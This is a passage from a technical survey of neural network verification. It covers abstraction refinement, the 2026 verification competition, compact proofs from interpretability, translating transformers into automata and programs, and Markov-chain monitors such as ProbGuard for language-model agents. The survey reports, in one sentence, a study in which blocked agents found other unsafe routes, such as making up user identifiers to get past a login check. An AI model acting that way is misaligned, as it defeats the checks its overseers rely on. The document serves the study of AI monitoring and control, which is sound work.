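Liu and colleagues compared their method with the 2019 method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each of four sizes of input change, allowing one hour per query. For the 2019 method, the table shows results from the better of its two ways of choosing a starting abstraction. The original networks have 300 hidden units.

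| Size of input change | Solved, 2019 method | Final hidden units | Solved, 2022 method | Final hidden units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 892 | 860 | 888 | 271 |
| 0.02 | 815 | 882 | 881 | 210 |
| 0.03 | 497 | 887 | 893 | 212 |
| 0.04 | 327 | 884 | 886 | 229 |

Even where both methods solved nearly everything, the 2019 method took more than 12 times as long. On a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, the 2022 method solved 20 of 25 hard queries within ten hours each, while Marabou alone solved 7. Both solved all 25 of the easiest queries, but Marabou alone was faster, averaging 60 seconds against 100.

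After each split, these methods start the next proof from scratch. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse part of the previous attempt. If the verifier has shown that no violation is possible while a merged unit is on, then after the split it can skip the case where both of the unit's parts are on, provided that it has made matching choices for the other units. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, this reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. The bookkeeping took nearly a tenth of the running time, and the method requires changes inside the verifier, whereas the other methods can use it unmodified.

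In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid refinement by changing the output limit as well as the network. In their example, the network computes 3 ReLU(10x) + 4 ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, and its output must not exceed 800. The output lies between 680 and 714. The merged network, 7 ReLU(10x), outputs between 1,400 and 1,470, which exceeds the limit. The only possible split restores the original network, so ordinary CEGAR takes longer than a direct proof. Because merging raised the output by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, Cohen and colleagues raise the limit for the merged network by the same amount, to 1,486, and the merged network meets it.

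However, the calculation uses 714 as an upper bound on the original output, and that bound already proves the limit of 800. In general, if l is a lower bound on the merged output, u is an upper bound on the original output and c is the limit, then the raised limit is c + l − u. The merged output is at least l, so it can stay within the raised limit only if u is at most c, and then u alone proves the property.

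The method still finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the 2019 method. Most of this gain probably comes from bounding the original network directly. With the loosest bounding method, it finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the 2019 method, and with a tighter one it finished 851.

Comparisons between these studies are unreliable. The 2019 method timed out on 116 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries in the tests of residual reasoning and on 501 of 900 in Cohen and colleagues' tests, although both used a two-hour limit.

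### What current verifiers refine

The leading verifiers now keep every unit of the network and refine the bounds on its values. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes the abstraction as the straight lines that enclose each ReLU unit, as in CROWN. If the proof fails, the verifier picks a unit that could be either on or off and treats the two cases separately. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so its error disappears. α,β-CROWN also refines its results with this procedure, called branch and bound.

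Most rules for picking the unit use the width of its range or an estimate of its average effect, without considering the counterexample. Li, Song and Li give an example of how this can go wrong. One unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and both affect the output equally. Their inputs at the spurious counterexample are 8 and 0. The upper line at those inputs is 1.0 above the true value for the wide unit and 2.0 above it for the narrow one, so splitting the narrow unit removes twice as much error. Their method picks units by the error at the counterexample, which takes almost no extra computation because the verifier has already computed the necessary bounds. On networks that classify small images, it needed fewer cases and less time than established rules.

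Counterexamples can also guide the order of the search. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) first explores the cases that seem most likely to contain a violation, without changing the splitting rule.

In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) use a form of merging from the reachability tool CORA. It removes units with similar ranges and adds the interval of everything they could contribute to the next layer. In the three-unit example, A and B together contribute between 0 and 3, so the abstract output is ReLU(10x) plus any value in that interval. Unlike freezing, this bounds the output from below as well as from above. The researchers propose that the software produce two proofs for an independent program to check, one that the abstract network is safe and one that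 it includes the original. They had not yet tested this scheme.

### Error bounds for single regions

Edwards and colleagues used a simpler kind of local refinement in their 2023 study of neural abstractions. They left the network unchanged and tightened the error bound separately for each of its regions. A single bound for the whole domain has to cover the worst region. Suppose two straight lines approximate √x between 0 and 1, meeting the curve at 0, 0.25 and 1. The largest error is 0.125 on the first piece but only 0.042 on the second. With one bound, the disturbance is three times as large as necessary on three quarters of the domain.

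After certifying the bound for the whole domain, the program estimates a smaller bound for each region from the samples in that region and runs the solver to try to prove it. If the solver finds a violation, the region keeps the original bound, which is still valid.

Edwards and colleagues tested this on the system Non-Lipschitz 2, with ten runs for each combination of shape and bounds:

| Shape | Error bounds | Average bound | Certification (seconds) | Flowpipe (seconds) | Flowpipes completed |
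| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| constant | one for all regions | 1.89 | 0.92 | 16.45 | 10 of 10 |
| constant | one per region | 1.20 | 1.27 | 7.87 | 10 of 10 |
| affine | one for all regions | 0.14 | 14.54 | 54.17 | 3 of 10 |
| affine | one per region | 0.07 | 16.46 | 39.67 | 6 of 10 |

For the constant shape, an extra third of a second of certification shortened flowpipe computation by more than eight seconds. The affine times are harder to compare because they average only the successful runs, three with one bound and six with separate bounds. The test covered only one system.

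This procedure tightens every region, whether or not the proof requires it. A CEGAR version would tighten only the regions that a spurious run passes through, but such a run is harder to find and test here than in a single network. Flowpipe software may report only that a computed set overlaps the bad states. Simulating the reference model from one starting state then doesn't show what happens from the others.

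### When refinement saves work

Refinement saves the most work when the reference model stays well within the limit, because most of the detail can then be left out. The three-unit network has a maximum of 13, so any single split is enough to prove a limit of 25, but no merged version would be enough to prove a limit of 13.5. The ACAS Xu results follow the same pattern. A larger input change leaves less room before the advice changes, and as the change grew from 0.01 to 0.04, the share of queries that the 2019 method solved fell from 99% to 36%. The 2022 method stayed above 97% throughout, so a better choice of what to remove can make up for a tighter property.

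Refinement is also less useful when the error comes from many places. In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) merged units that behave alike on sample inputs, verified the smaller network, and transferred the proof to the original by adding up the merging error layer by layer. Their network had 1,800 hidden units, and direct verification proved it robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 265 units removed, they could transfer the proof for 195 images in 36 minutes. The number fell to 190 images with 275 units removed, 63 with 325 removed, and none with 350 removed, although the smallest network was itself robust on 196. Their method does not include refinement, but a refinement step would have had no single unit to repair, because errors from several layers had added up.

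The inclusion step in these proofs is also weak, because Ashok and colleagues measure the distance between merged units only on the sample inputs. An error measured on samples does not guarantee inclusion at the other inputs near an image.

When refinement rebuilds the full network, the extra time compared with a direct proof depends on how quickly verification time grows with network size. If each extra unit doubled the time, the failed attempts together would take less time than the final one, so rebuilding the network unit by unit would take at most twice as long as a direct proof. With slower growth, the failed attempts take more time relative to the final one. The network rebuilt by the 2019 method can also be up to four times as large as the original.

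For neuron merging, the procedure is guaranteed to end if the underlying verifier always finishes. The method merges neurons only at the start, so after finitely many splits the abstract network is equivalent to the original and no spurious counterexamples remain. Branch and bound on a ReLU network also ends, because the units have only finitely many on-off patterns. Neither guarantee limits how long the proof will take, and many of the ACAS Xu queries ran out of time.

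Refining a neural abstraction of a dynamical system is not guaranteed to terminate, because the network usually never matches the reference model exactly and the error bound ε can always be tightened further. If the reference model stays some distance from the bad states over a finite horizon, and the network's slopes stay bounded as ε shrinks, then a small enough ε makes the abstraction safe too. The software must still find that abstraction and compute its reachable set tightly enough to prove it safe. If the reference model comes arbitrarily close to a bad state without entering it, every refinement may produce another spurious counterexample.

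## Proofs about transformers and other large networks

Most of the networks discussed so far had fewer than ten inputs and a few hundred units. The language models behind current AI agents have billions of parameters, and nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of items, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and uses an operation called attention to combine information from different positions. Applying the four-premise argument to such a network requires an abstraction that includes the network (premise 1) and bounds on that abstraction tight enough to exclude the bad states (premise 2).

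### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The 2026 neural network verification competition shows roughly where the limits of verification are. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. For each question, the verifier had to prove that a property holds for every input in some region, or find a counterexample, before time ran out. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 correct answers. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

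The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks. Time limits are averages per question.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
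| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

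The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers and three attention heads. They classify small colour images and get about 60% right. Ordinary transformers rescale the values inside each layer by an amount that depends on the input. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced this step with a fixed rescaling, which is linear and therefore much easier to bound. The property to be proved is that the classification stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Each of the 3,072 values can still take up to three levels, which allows around 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different images.

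Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. That result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "safe" would probably also have scored 100%. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and it solved only 24.5% of the questions on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, against 80% for α,β-CROWN.

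The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties allowed changes to between one pixel and the whole image, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. The benchmark's description omits how far each pixel could change, which matters as much as the number of pixels.

Even networks trained for verification can be hard to verify. Certified training adds a penalty for loose bounds to make the finished network easier to prove robust. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. Those checks alone would take almost 35 days if run one after another.

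Timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. For image changes of 2/255, the standard network was proved robust on 66.0% of images and the checks timed out on another 6.6%, so its true robustness is between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version classified more unaltered images correctly, but its true robustness could be between 60.3% and 74.6%. For changes of 8/255, only about 1.3% of the checks timed out, but the networks trained for that setting classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly.

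For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these checks, 18 of which had timed out before. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

### Why parameter count misleads

The tool PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter image network but none on the quadrotor benchmark, whose network has 275 parameters. It had much less time per question there, but other features of the problem also affect how much computation verification takes.

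The computation needed for verification depends partly on the size of the input region, because a larger region can let more units switch on or off. For example, if x ranges from 0 to 0.4, the unit ReLU(x − 0.5) is always off, and the verifier can treat it as the constant 0. If x ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the unit can be on or off, and the verifier may have to split it into two cases. A small change to one pixel can leave nearly every unit of a huge network fixed. The camera-movement benchmark has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 questions. However, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the input regions are small.

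A network can become harder to verify even when its output stays exactly the same. A benchmark called ReluSplitter rewrites networks so that fixed units can switch on and off. For example, if x is always between 1 and 2, the unit ReLU(x) is always on and equals x. The expression ReLU(x − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x) + 1.5 also equals x, but both of its units can switch.

A verifier can cut a large network's input region into boxes if the network has few inputs, as with the Lorenz networks. Five tools answered all 32 questions about the lattice networks, which have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. For image networks, the verifier has to split units instead.

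The precision needed also depends on the property being proved. For the quadrotor, the verifier must prove that a learned measure of the distance from rest, similar to an energy, decreases at every step throughout a region of states. Near the resting point, the decrease can be so small that even a slightly loose bound fails to prove it. Bounds can be much looser for a classifier that is confident about an image.

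None of these features guarantees an easy proof. Another benchmark encodes logic puzzles as networks with one hidden layer and at most 35,000 parameters. Proving the property for one of these networks means proving that its puzzle has no solution. No known algorithm solves all such puzzles quickly, so some small networks will be hard for any current verifier.

### A verified classifier on top of an unverified language model

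The safeNLP benchmark is the closest to the language models that people use. It covers two kinds of message that a chatbot has to recognise, medical queries and questions about whether it is human. Its proposers suggest that a verified classifier could screen messages before they reach a larger system.

To build each question, the proposers took a sentence and made variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning. The proposers then drew the smallest box around all the variants' embeddings. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 units, gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

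α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 1,080 questions. The property held in 418 cases and failed in 662.

A successful proof covers the classifier but not Sentence-BERT, which computes the classifier's input. The box contains the variants that the proposers generated, but Sentence-BERT may map a user's phrasing to a point outside it, so inclusion is guaranteed only for the tested wordings. Precision is also uncertain, because the box contains many points that correspond to no sentence. If the embeddings of two sentences differ in all 30 entries, the box they define has over a billion corners. A counterexample at one of those corners may be spurious, and so may some of the 662 failures.

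To close the gap, someone would have to bound Sentence-BERT's output for every wording of the question. Listing the wordings is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token messages. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that, in the worst case, a verifier treating the model as a black box would have to try every one.

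A chatbot's replies add a feedback loop, because the model runs once for each token it writes and each new token becomes part of its next input. If the bounds leave two possible tokens at every step, a twenty-token reply has about a million possible versions to check. The competition's networks mostly run only once per question.

### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

A proof about a network can avoid checking every input if it uses facts about how the network computes its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such facts by studying a network's weights to recover the algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such findings to shorten proofs about small transformers.

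"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention layer with a single head and no MLP layers. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

The aim was to prove a lower bound on this accuracy with less computation. Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number from the network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the program. They compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

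| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without correcting for shared terms | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The shortcuts depend on how the networks find the largest number. Attention gives each number in the sequence a weight, and the network copies mainly from the numbers with the most weight. In these networks, the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. If the sequence contains 50 and 45, the 50 gets roughly 480 times as much weight, so the network outputs 50.

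The second strategy in the table uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. To verify the sequence 20, 31, 50, 44, the program checks simpler sequences that keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 44, and contain at most one other value, such as 20, 20, 50, 44 and 31, 31, 50, 44. If the network is right on all of them, it must also be right on the original. There are far fewer of these simpler sequences, and the program can calculate the network's main tables once and reuse them. The bound drops to 95.3% because the program counts a sequence as wrong whenever the network fails on one of its simplified versions, even if the network gets the original sequence right.

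To cut the work by another factor of 16, the program stops checking each small number separately and assumes that the network copies whichever one would give the worst result. This loosens the bound less than it otherwise would because the attention gives very little weight to numbers well below the largest. Without knowing how the attention works, we would get a useless bound from this assumption.

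The program also has to bound several parts of the network separately, which brings back the dependency problem from the analysis of learned controllers. Suppose one part contributes 10y and another −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is z, so it is never below −0.1. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10.1, a total of −10.1, because it uses y = 0 for one part and y = 1 for the other. Gross and colleagues first move the average effect of y from the second part to the first, where it cancels, and the remaining terms have the correct minimum of −0.1. This correction raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

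They also estimated how much of each network a proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers one would still need to describe its behaviour. The count is about a billion when the proof tries every input, 16,000 when it uses the simplified sequences, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shortest proofs. The quality of the explanation also affected the bounds. Among proofs that approximate the attention scores with a single simple pattern, the bounds were generally tighter for networks whose scores fit the pattern more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

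### How small unexplained errors add up

An explanation of a network usually describes the main pattern and leaves small, noise-like deviations unexplained. A proof has to assume that these deviations combine in the worst possible way unless it can show otherwise.

Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of size 0.1, with signs that behave as if they were random. The total error is typically about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless it rules out the case where all the signs match. When errors pass through several layers, each layer can also amplify the errors from the one before.

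Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single layer, where the table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Approximating the finished table with one simple pattern worked well because the remaining error was small. Approximating each matrix first takes less computation, but the worst-case error of the product was then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

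They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a network with many layers. If so, more interpretability research would not remove the obstacle. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case bounds, but this would give up the guarantee.

### Average accuracy and worst-case safety

The trade-off resembles the one in reachability analysis. In both, the calculation that needs less compute covers many cases at once and assumes the worst about them, so its result is looser but still true. This looseness accumulates over a network's layers much as it does over time steps in reachability analysis.

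A reachability proof establishes nothing about safety unless it excludes every bad state, but a compact proof gives a true lower bound on accuracy even when it is loose. A bound of 95.3% means that the program proved the answer correct for that share of inputs and left about 790,000 sequences undecided. If a network responded dangerously to one particular input, that input could be among them. The networks each get about 13,000 sequences wrong on average, so a claim that one never fails would usually be false.

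The percentages also rest on the assumption that every sequence is equally likely. Gross and colleagues note that the method extends easily to other distributions, but someone has to specify the distribution. For a deployed chatbot, nobody knows the distribution of future messages, and some users will look for inputs that make it fail.

The operation counts leave out the time researchers spent working out how the networks function. That work can be reused when many networks share the same algorithm. Here, the interpretation came from one network and held for all 151, and the method also worked on another 604 networks trained on sequences of different lengths. Whether a large language model would allow such reuse is unknown. Gross and colleagues also found no shortcut for the part of the network that copies the chosen number, although its function is simple to describe.

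In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) later considered compact proofs as a way to judge explanations. They describe a case in which two research groups explained the same network with incompatible mechanisms, both apparently valid. They compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs promising because the proofs meet many of the criteria. A wrong explanation can sound convincing, but it tends to give a loose bound. The comparison is philosophical and does not extend the proofs to larger networks. Jaburi had contributed part of a proof to the original work.

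### Translating transformers into automata

One could translate a transformer into a type of model for which verification methods already exist, and analyse that model instead. Agarwal and colleagues propose weighted automata. A weighted automaton has finitely many states and reads a text one token at a time. Each transition between states carries a weight. To compute the output for a text, the automaton multiplies the weights along each path through the states and adds up the products from all paths.

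The translated transformers have a single attention layer and no information about word order, except which token comes last. Such a model gives the same output for "dog bites man today" and "man bites dog today".

The first of the translation's two steps rewrites attention as a running calculation of the total weight and the weighted average. If the first token has weight 1 and value 2, the total is 1 and the average is 2. If the next has weight 3 and value 6, the total becomes 4 and the average becomes (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5, which is exactly what attention computes. The published formula then divides by the total weight again, which would give 1.25. Leaving out that extra division corrects the formula.

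This step is exact, but it assumes the last token is known from the start, because that token determines all the weights. With one layer, software could run a separate calculation for each possible last token. In a deeper transformer, the weights in later layers depend on the whole text, so covering each possible last token would not be enough.

The running totals can take infinitely many values, so the second step approximates them with a finite automaton. This step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, both up to a chosen length, and fills in the model's output for each combination. A standard matrix method then finds a small automaton that approximately reproduces the table. The automaton is exact up to the chosen length if it has as many states as the table's rank, which is the number of independent rows. With fewer states,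 the error bound depends on what the method discarded.

The size of the table makes this impractical for language. With two symbols and a maximum length of 10, the table has 2,047 beginnings and as many endings, so it requires about 4 million outputs. With 50,000 tokens, even a maximum length of 2 requires about 6 × 10¹⁸. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with length, and they have not tried the method on real transformers.

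The table also defeats the purpose of the abstraction, because filling it in requires running the transformer on every text up to twice the chosen length. The software could then check a property of the outputs directly, without an automaton. The automaton would save work only on longer texts, but the error bound for individual texts does not cover them. Sampling part of the table would take less computation, but would turn a guarantee about every text into a statistical one.

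Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test that uses only samples of a model's output. It is meant to decide whether the differences between the model's and a given automaton's probabilities, summed over all possible texts, total less than ε. As stated, the test must distinguish totals just below ε from totals just above it, which no fixed number of samples can do. A working version would need a gap between the totals it must accept and those it must reject. Even a reliable test would not establish inclusion, because with ε = 0.01, half a percent of the model's outputs could be texts that the automaton never produces.

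### Translating transformers into readable programs

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, use programs in place of automata. The programs are written in C-RASP, a language that can count how often something has occurred so far in a text and compare the counts. For example, a program can check whether brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the text if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end.

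Researchers have proved that C-RASP matches certain idealised types of transformer, and they conjecture that it captures every task of this kind that a transformer can learn on short texts and then perform on longer ones. C-RASP can express whether a text contains more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is even, which transformers also have difficulty learning.

Jiang and colleagues translate the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and check them with an existing verifier, Kind 2. The translation is exact, and the proofs cover texts of any length. Kind 2 can prove that two programs accept the same texts, or that one accepts only texts that the other accepts. If the claim is false, Kind 2 may find a text that disproves it. No algorithm can settle every such question, so some checks may never finish.

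In one experiment, the software looked for a smaller program equivalent to a given one, using each counterexample to guide the next attempt. It succeeded on 15 of 18 small tasks within a 300-second limit, and the checks took between 10 and 91 seconds per task. In another experiment, it had to find a program that fitted a set of examples and stayed within a given specification, and it succeeded on 11 of the 18 tasks.

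The software learns all of these programs from example texts labelled as correct or incorrect, not from trained transformers. It makes random changes to a program and mostly keeps those that improve it. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP apply only to the idealised types. For balanced brackets, the program learned from examples alone classified 99.5% of test texts correctly. A transformer trained on the same examples might make different mistakes, so a proof about the program would not establish anything about the transformer.

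Using such a program as an abstraction would require a proof that it includes the transformer's behaviour on every text. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that verifying transformers on texts of unlimited length is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Limiting text length makes the problem solvable in principle, because only finitely many texts remain, but with an ordinary vocabulary there are far too many to check one by one.

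## Markov models of agents estimated from their traces

Every abstraction so far has started from a reference model given as equations or network weights. An agent driven by a language model rarely has a usable one. Its developer may keep the weights private, the proofs in the previous section do not extend to networks of that size, and nobody has equations for the websites, tools and people the agent deals with. Engineers can still record what happens each time the agent runs, estimate a model from these records, called traces, and analyse that model instead.

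### From counts to probabilities

The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent many times and record the state of the agent and its surroundings as it works.
2. Reduce each recorded state to a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on. Each combination of answers is one abstract state, so n facts give at most 2ⁿ of them.
3. Count how often each abstract state follows each other one, and turn the counts into probabilities.
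4. Compute the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, starting from each abstract state.

Step 3 produces a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a finite set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. In a Markov chain, these probabilities depend only on the present state, however the system got there. Step 4 is probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a run is to break a rule, whereas ordinary model checking looks for any run that does.

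Suppose a household agent cooks dinner 82 times, always starting in the kitchen with the stove on. A safety rule forbids leaving the stove unattended for more than ten minutes. The traces contain 100 periods in the kitchen, 82 at the start of a run and 18 after the agent returned from another room. The agent finished the meal in 80 of these periods and left the kitchen in the other 20. It came back 18 times and stayed away too long twice, which ended the run each time.

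Let p be the chance of an eventual violation when the agent is in the kitchen, and q the chance when it is away. The counts give

p = 0.2q and q = 0.1 + 0.9p,

so p is 2.4% and q is 12.2%. A program such as PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, solves the same kind of equations for chains with many more states.

Counting whole runs gives the same estimate for the start of a run, since 2 violations in 82 runs is also 2.4%. The two methods always agree there if every recorded run has ended and the chain's probabilities are the raw proportions. The chain also gives an estimate partway through a run, which lets a monitor react before a violation occurs.

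A model of this kind doesn't guarantee inclusion, because any transition missing from the traces gets a probability of zero even though the agent may make it later. Letting the abstract agent take any available action would avoid this but make the model far more pessimistic. The usual substitute for inclusion is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. One example is a guarantee that the computed probability is within 0.05 of the true one for at least 95% of the sets of traces one could have collected.

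### A distilled policy

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, applied the idea to controllers trained by reinforcement learning in environments whose equations are unknown. They train a neural network called a variational autoencoder on the controller's traces instead of asking an expert for yes-or-no facts. The network learns to assign each real state one of finitely many codes. It also learns a finite set of abstract actions, a rule for turning each into a real action, and the probabilities of moving from code to code. These make up a small model of the environment. The network also learns a simplified controller, called the distilled policy, that picks an abstract action for each code. The small model and the distilled policy together form a Markov chain that PRISM can check.

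Delgrange and colleagues measure the small model's error by comparing its probabilities for the next code with those in the real environment, then averaging the difference over the states that the distilled policy visits. They use samples to compute a PAC bound on this average. As before, small errors accumulate. If the average difference is 0.001 per step and the run starts from the policy's usual mix of states, the model's probability for an event within 100 steps can be off by up to 0.1.

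An average over visited states can hide large errors in rare ones. A bound over all states would avoid this, but according to Delgrange and colleagues, it is often infeasible to measure. Their method assumes that the process settles into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where it started, and it requires that safe and unsafe states never share a code.

The guarantee covers the distilled policy, not the original controller. The original supplies the training traces, but the two may act differently in the same state, and the bound does not limit that difference. An engineer who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the distilled policy, together with the learned codes. That may be acceptable for a machine with a narrow task, but a language model agent reduced to a finite table of situations and actions would probably lose the abilities people use it for.

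### A monitor that predicts violations

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the Markov chain to monitor the agent without changing it. A domain expert defines the unsafe states, chooses the facts and lists any impossible transitions, such as a crashed car reaching its destination. The program that reduces household states to facts is about 200 lines long. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current abstract state and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

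The monitor can intervene by stopping the agent or adding a warning to its prompt. The warning includes the safety rule, the current abstract state and the transition that makes the prediction risky. The agent can ignore the warning, because the monitor does not override its choice of action.

For household agents, ProbGuard uses Laplace smoothing instead of raw proportions. It adds one imaginary observation to every transition the expert allows, so that unseen transitions keep some probability. This matters a good deal when there is little data. Suppose the traces contain five visits to a state with three allowed successors, one of them unsafe, and the agent never moved to the unsafe one. Smoothing gives that successor a probability of 1/8. The chance of staying safe is then at most 87.5%, so a threshold of 90% triggers an intervention even though the state has never led to harm.

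The household tests used simulated tasks and an agent driven by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model well behind current ones. Wang and colleagues estimated each task's Markov chain from 30 traces. The table gives their results, and its last column, calculated from them, shows the completion rate that would remain if one cancelled runs at random before they started until the unsafe rate fell to the same level.

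| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Completed with random halting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 40.63% | 59.38% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 42.6% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31.2% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 7.6% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 20.6% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completion rate, both better results than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. The monitor always beat random halting, though only slightly at the loosest threshold. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares of runs add up to 100%. With warnings, 38% of runs were neither unsafe nor completed, which means much of the safety gain came from tasks the agent no longer finished.

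There is little other evidence to compare with these results. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour, and only ProbGuard was built on a probabilistic model of the agent. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. They also describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents found other unsafe routes, such as making up user identifiers to get past a login check.

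### The driving tests

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Apollo contains no language model, so these tests provide some evidence about the monitor but none about how well Markov chains describe language model agents.

Several of the traffic rules have deadlines. One requires the car to stop within ten seconds when it meets a yellow light with a stop line ahead. The car's current state doesn't show how long it has been approaching the line, so the monitor adds a countdown to the model. It starts at 100 steps of a tenth of a second, and a violation occurs if the countdown reaches zero before the car stops.

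A violation eventually happened in seven scenarios. The table summarises how many seconds before the violation the monitor raised an alarm, and how often it raised one in safe runs.

| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median | Longest | Safe runs with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 6.22 | 15.84 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 9.33 | 23.02 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 15.84 | 38.66 | 100% |

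The longest warnings came from a threshold at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so they don't show that it can tell dangerous runs from safe ones. At 0.3, the only threshold without false alarms, the monitor gave more than six seconds of warning in four scenarios and less than one second in the other three.

In a left-turn scenario, the chain's estimated collision risk for a slow-moving car was 47.15% with no priority vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and 56.78% with a priority vehicle present. Wang and colleagues call such estimates well calibrated, but they report no comparison between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

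### How many visits a guarantee requires

An estimated transition probability is never exact, and the question is how far errors in many of them can move the final answer. Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, observe that earlier guarantees covered only the individual transitions, with unclear implications for the system's overall behaviour. They derived a bound on the overall behaviour, which Wang and colleagues use to calculate how much data would be enough. For each abstract state, the number of recorded visits n has to satisfy

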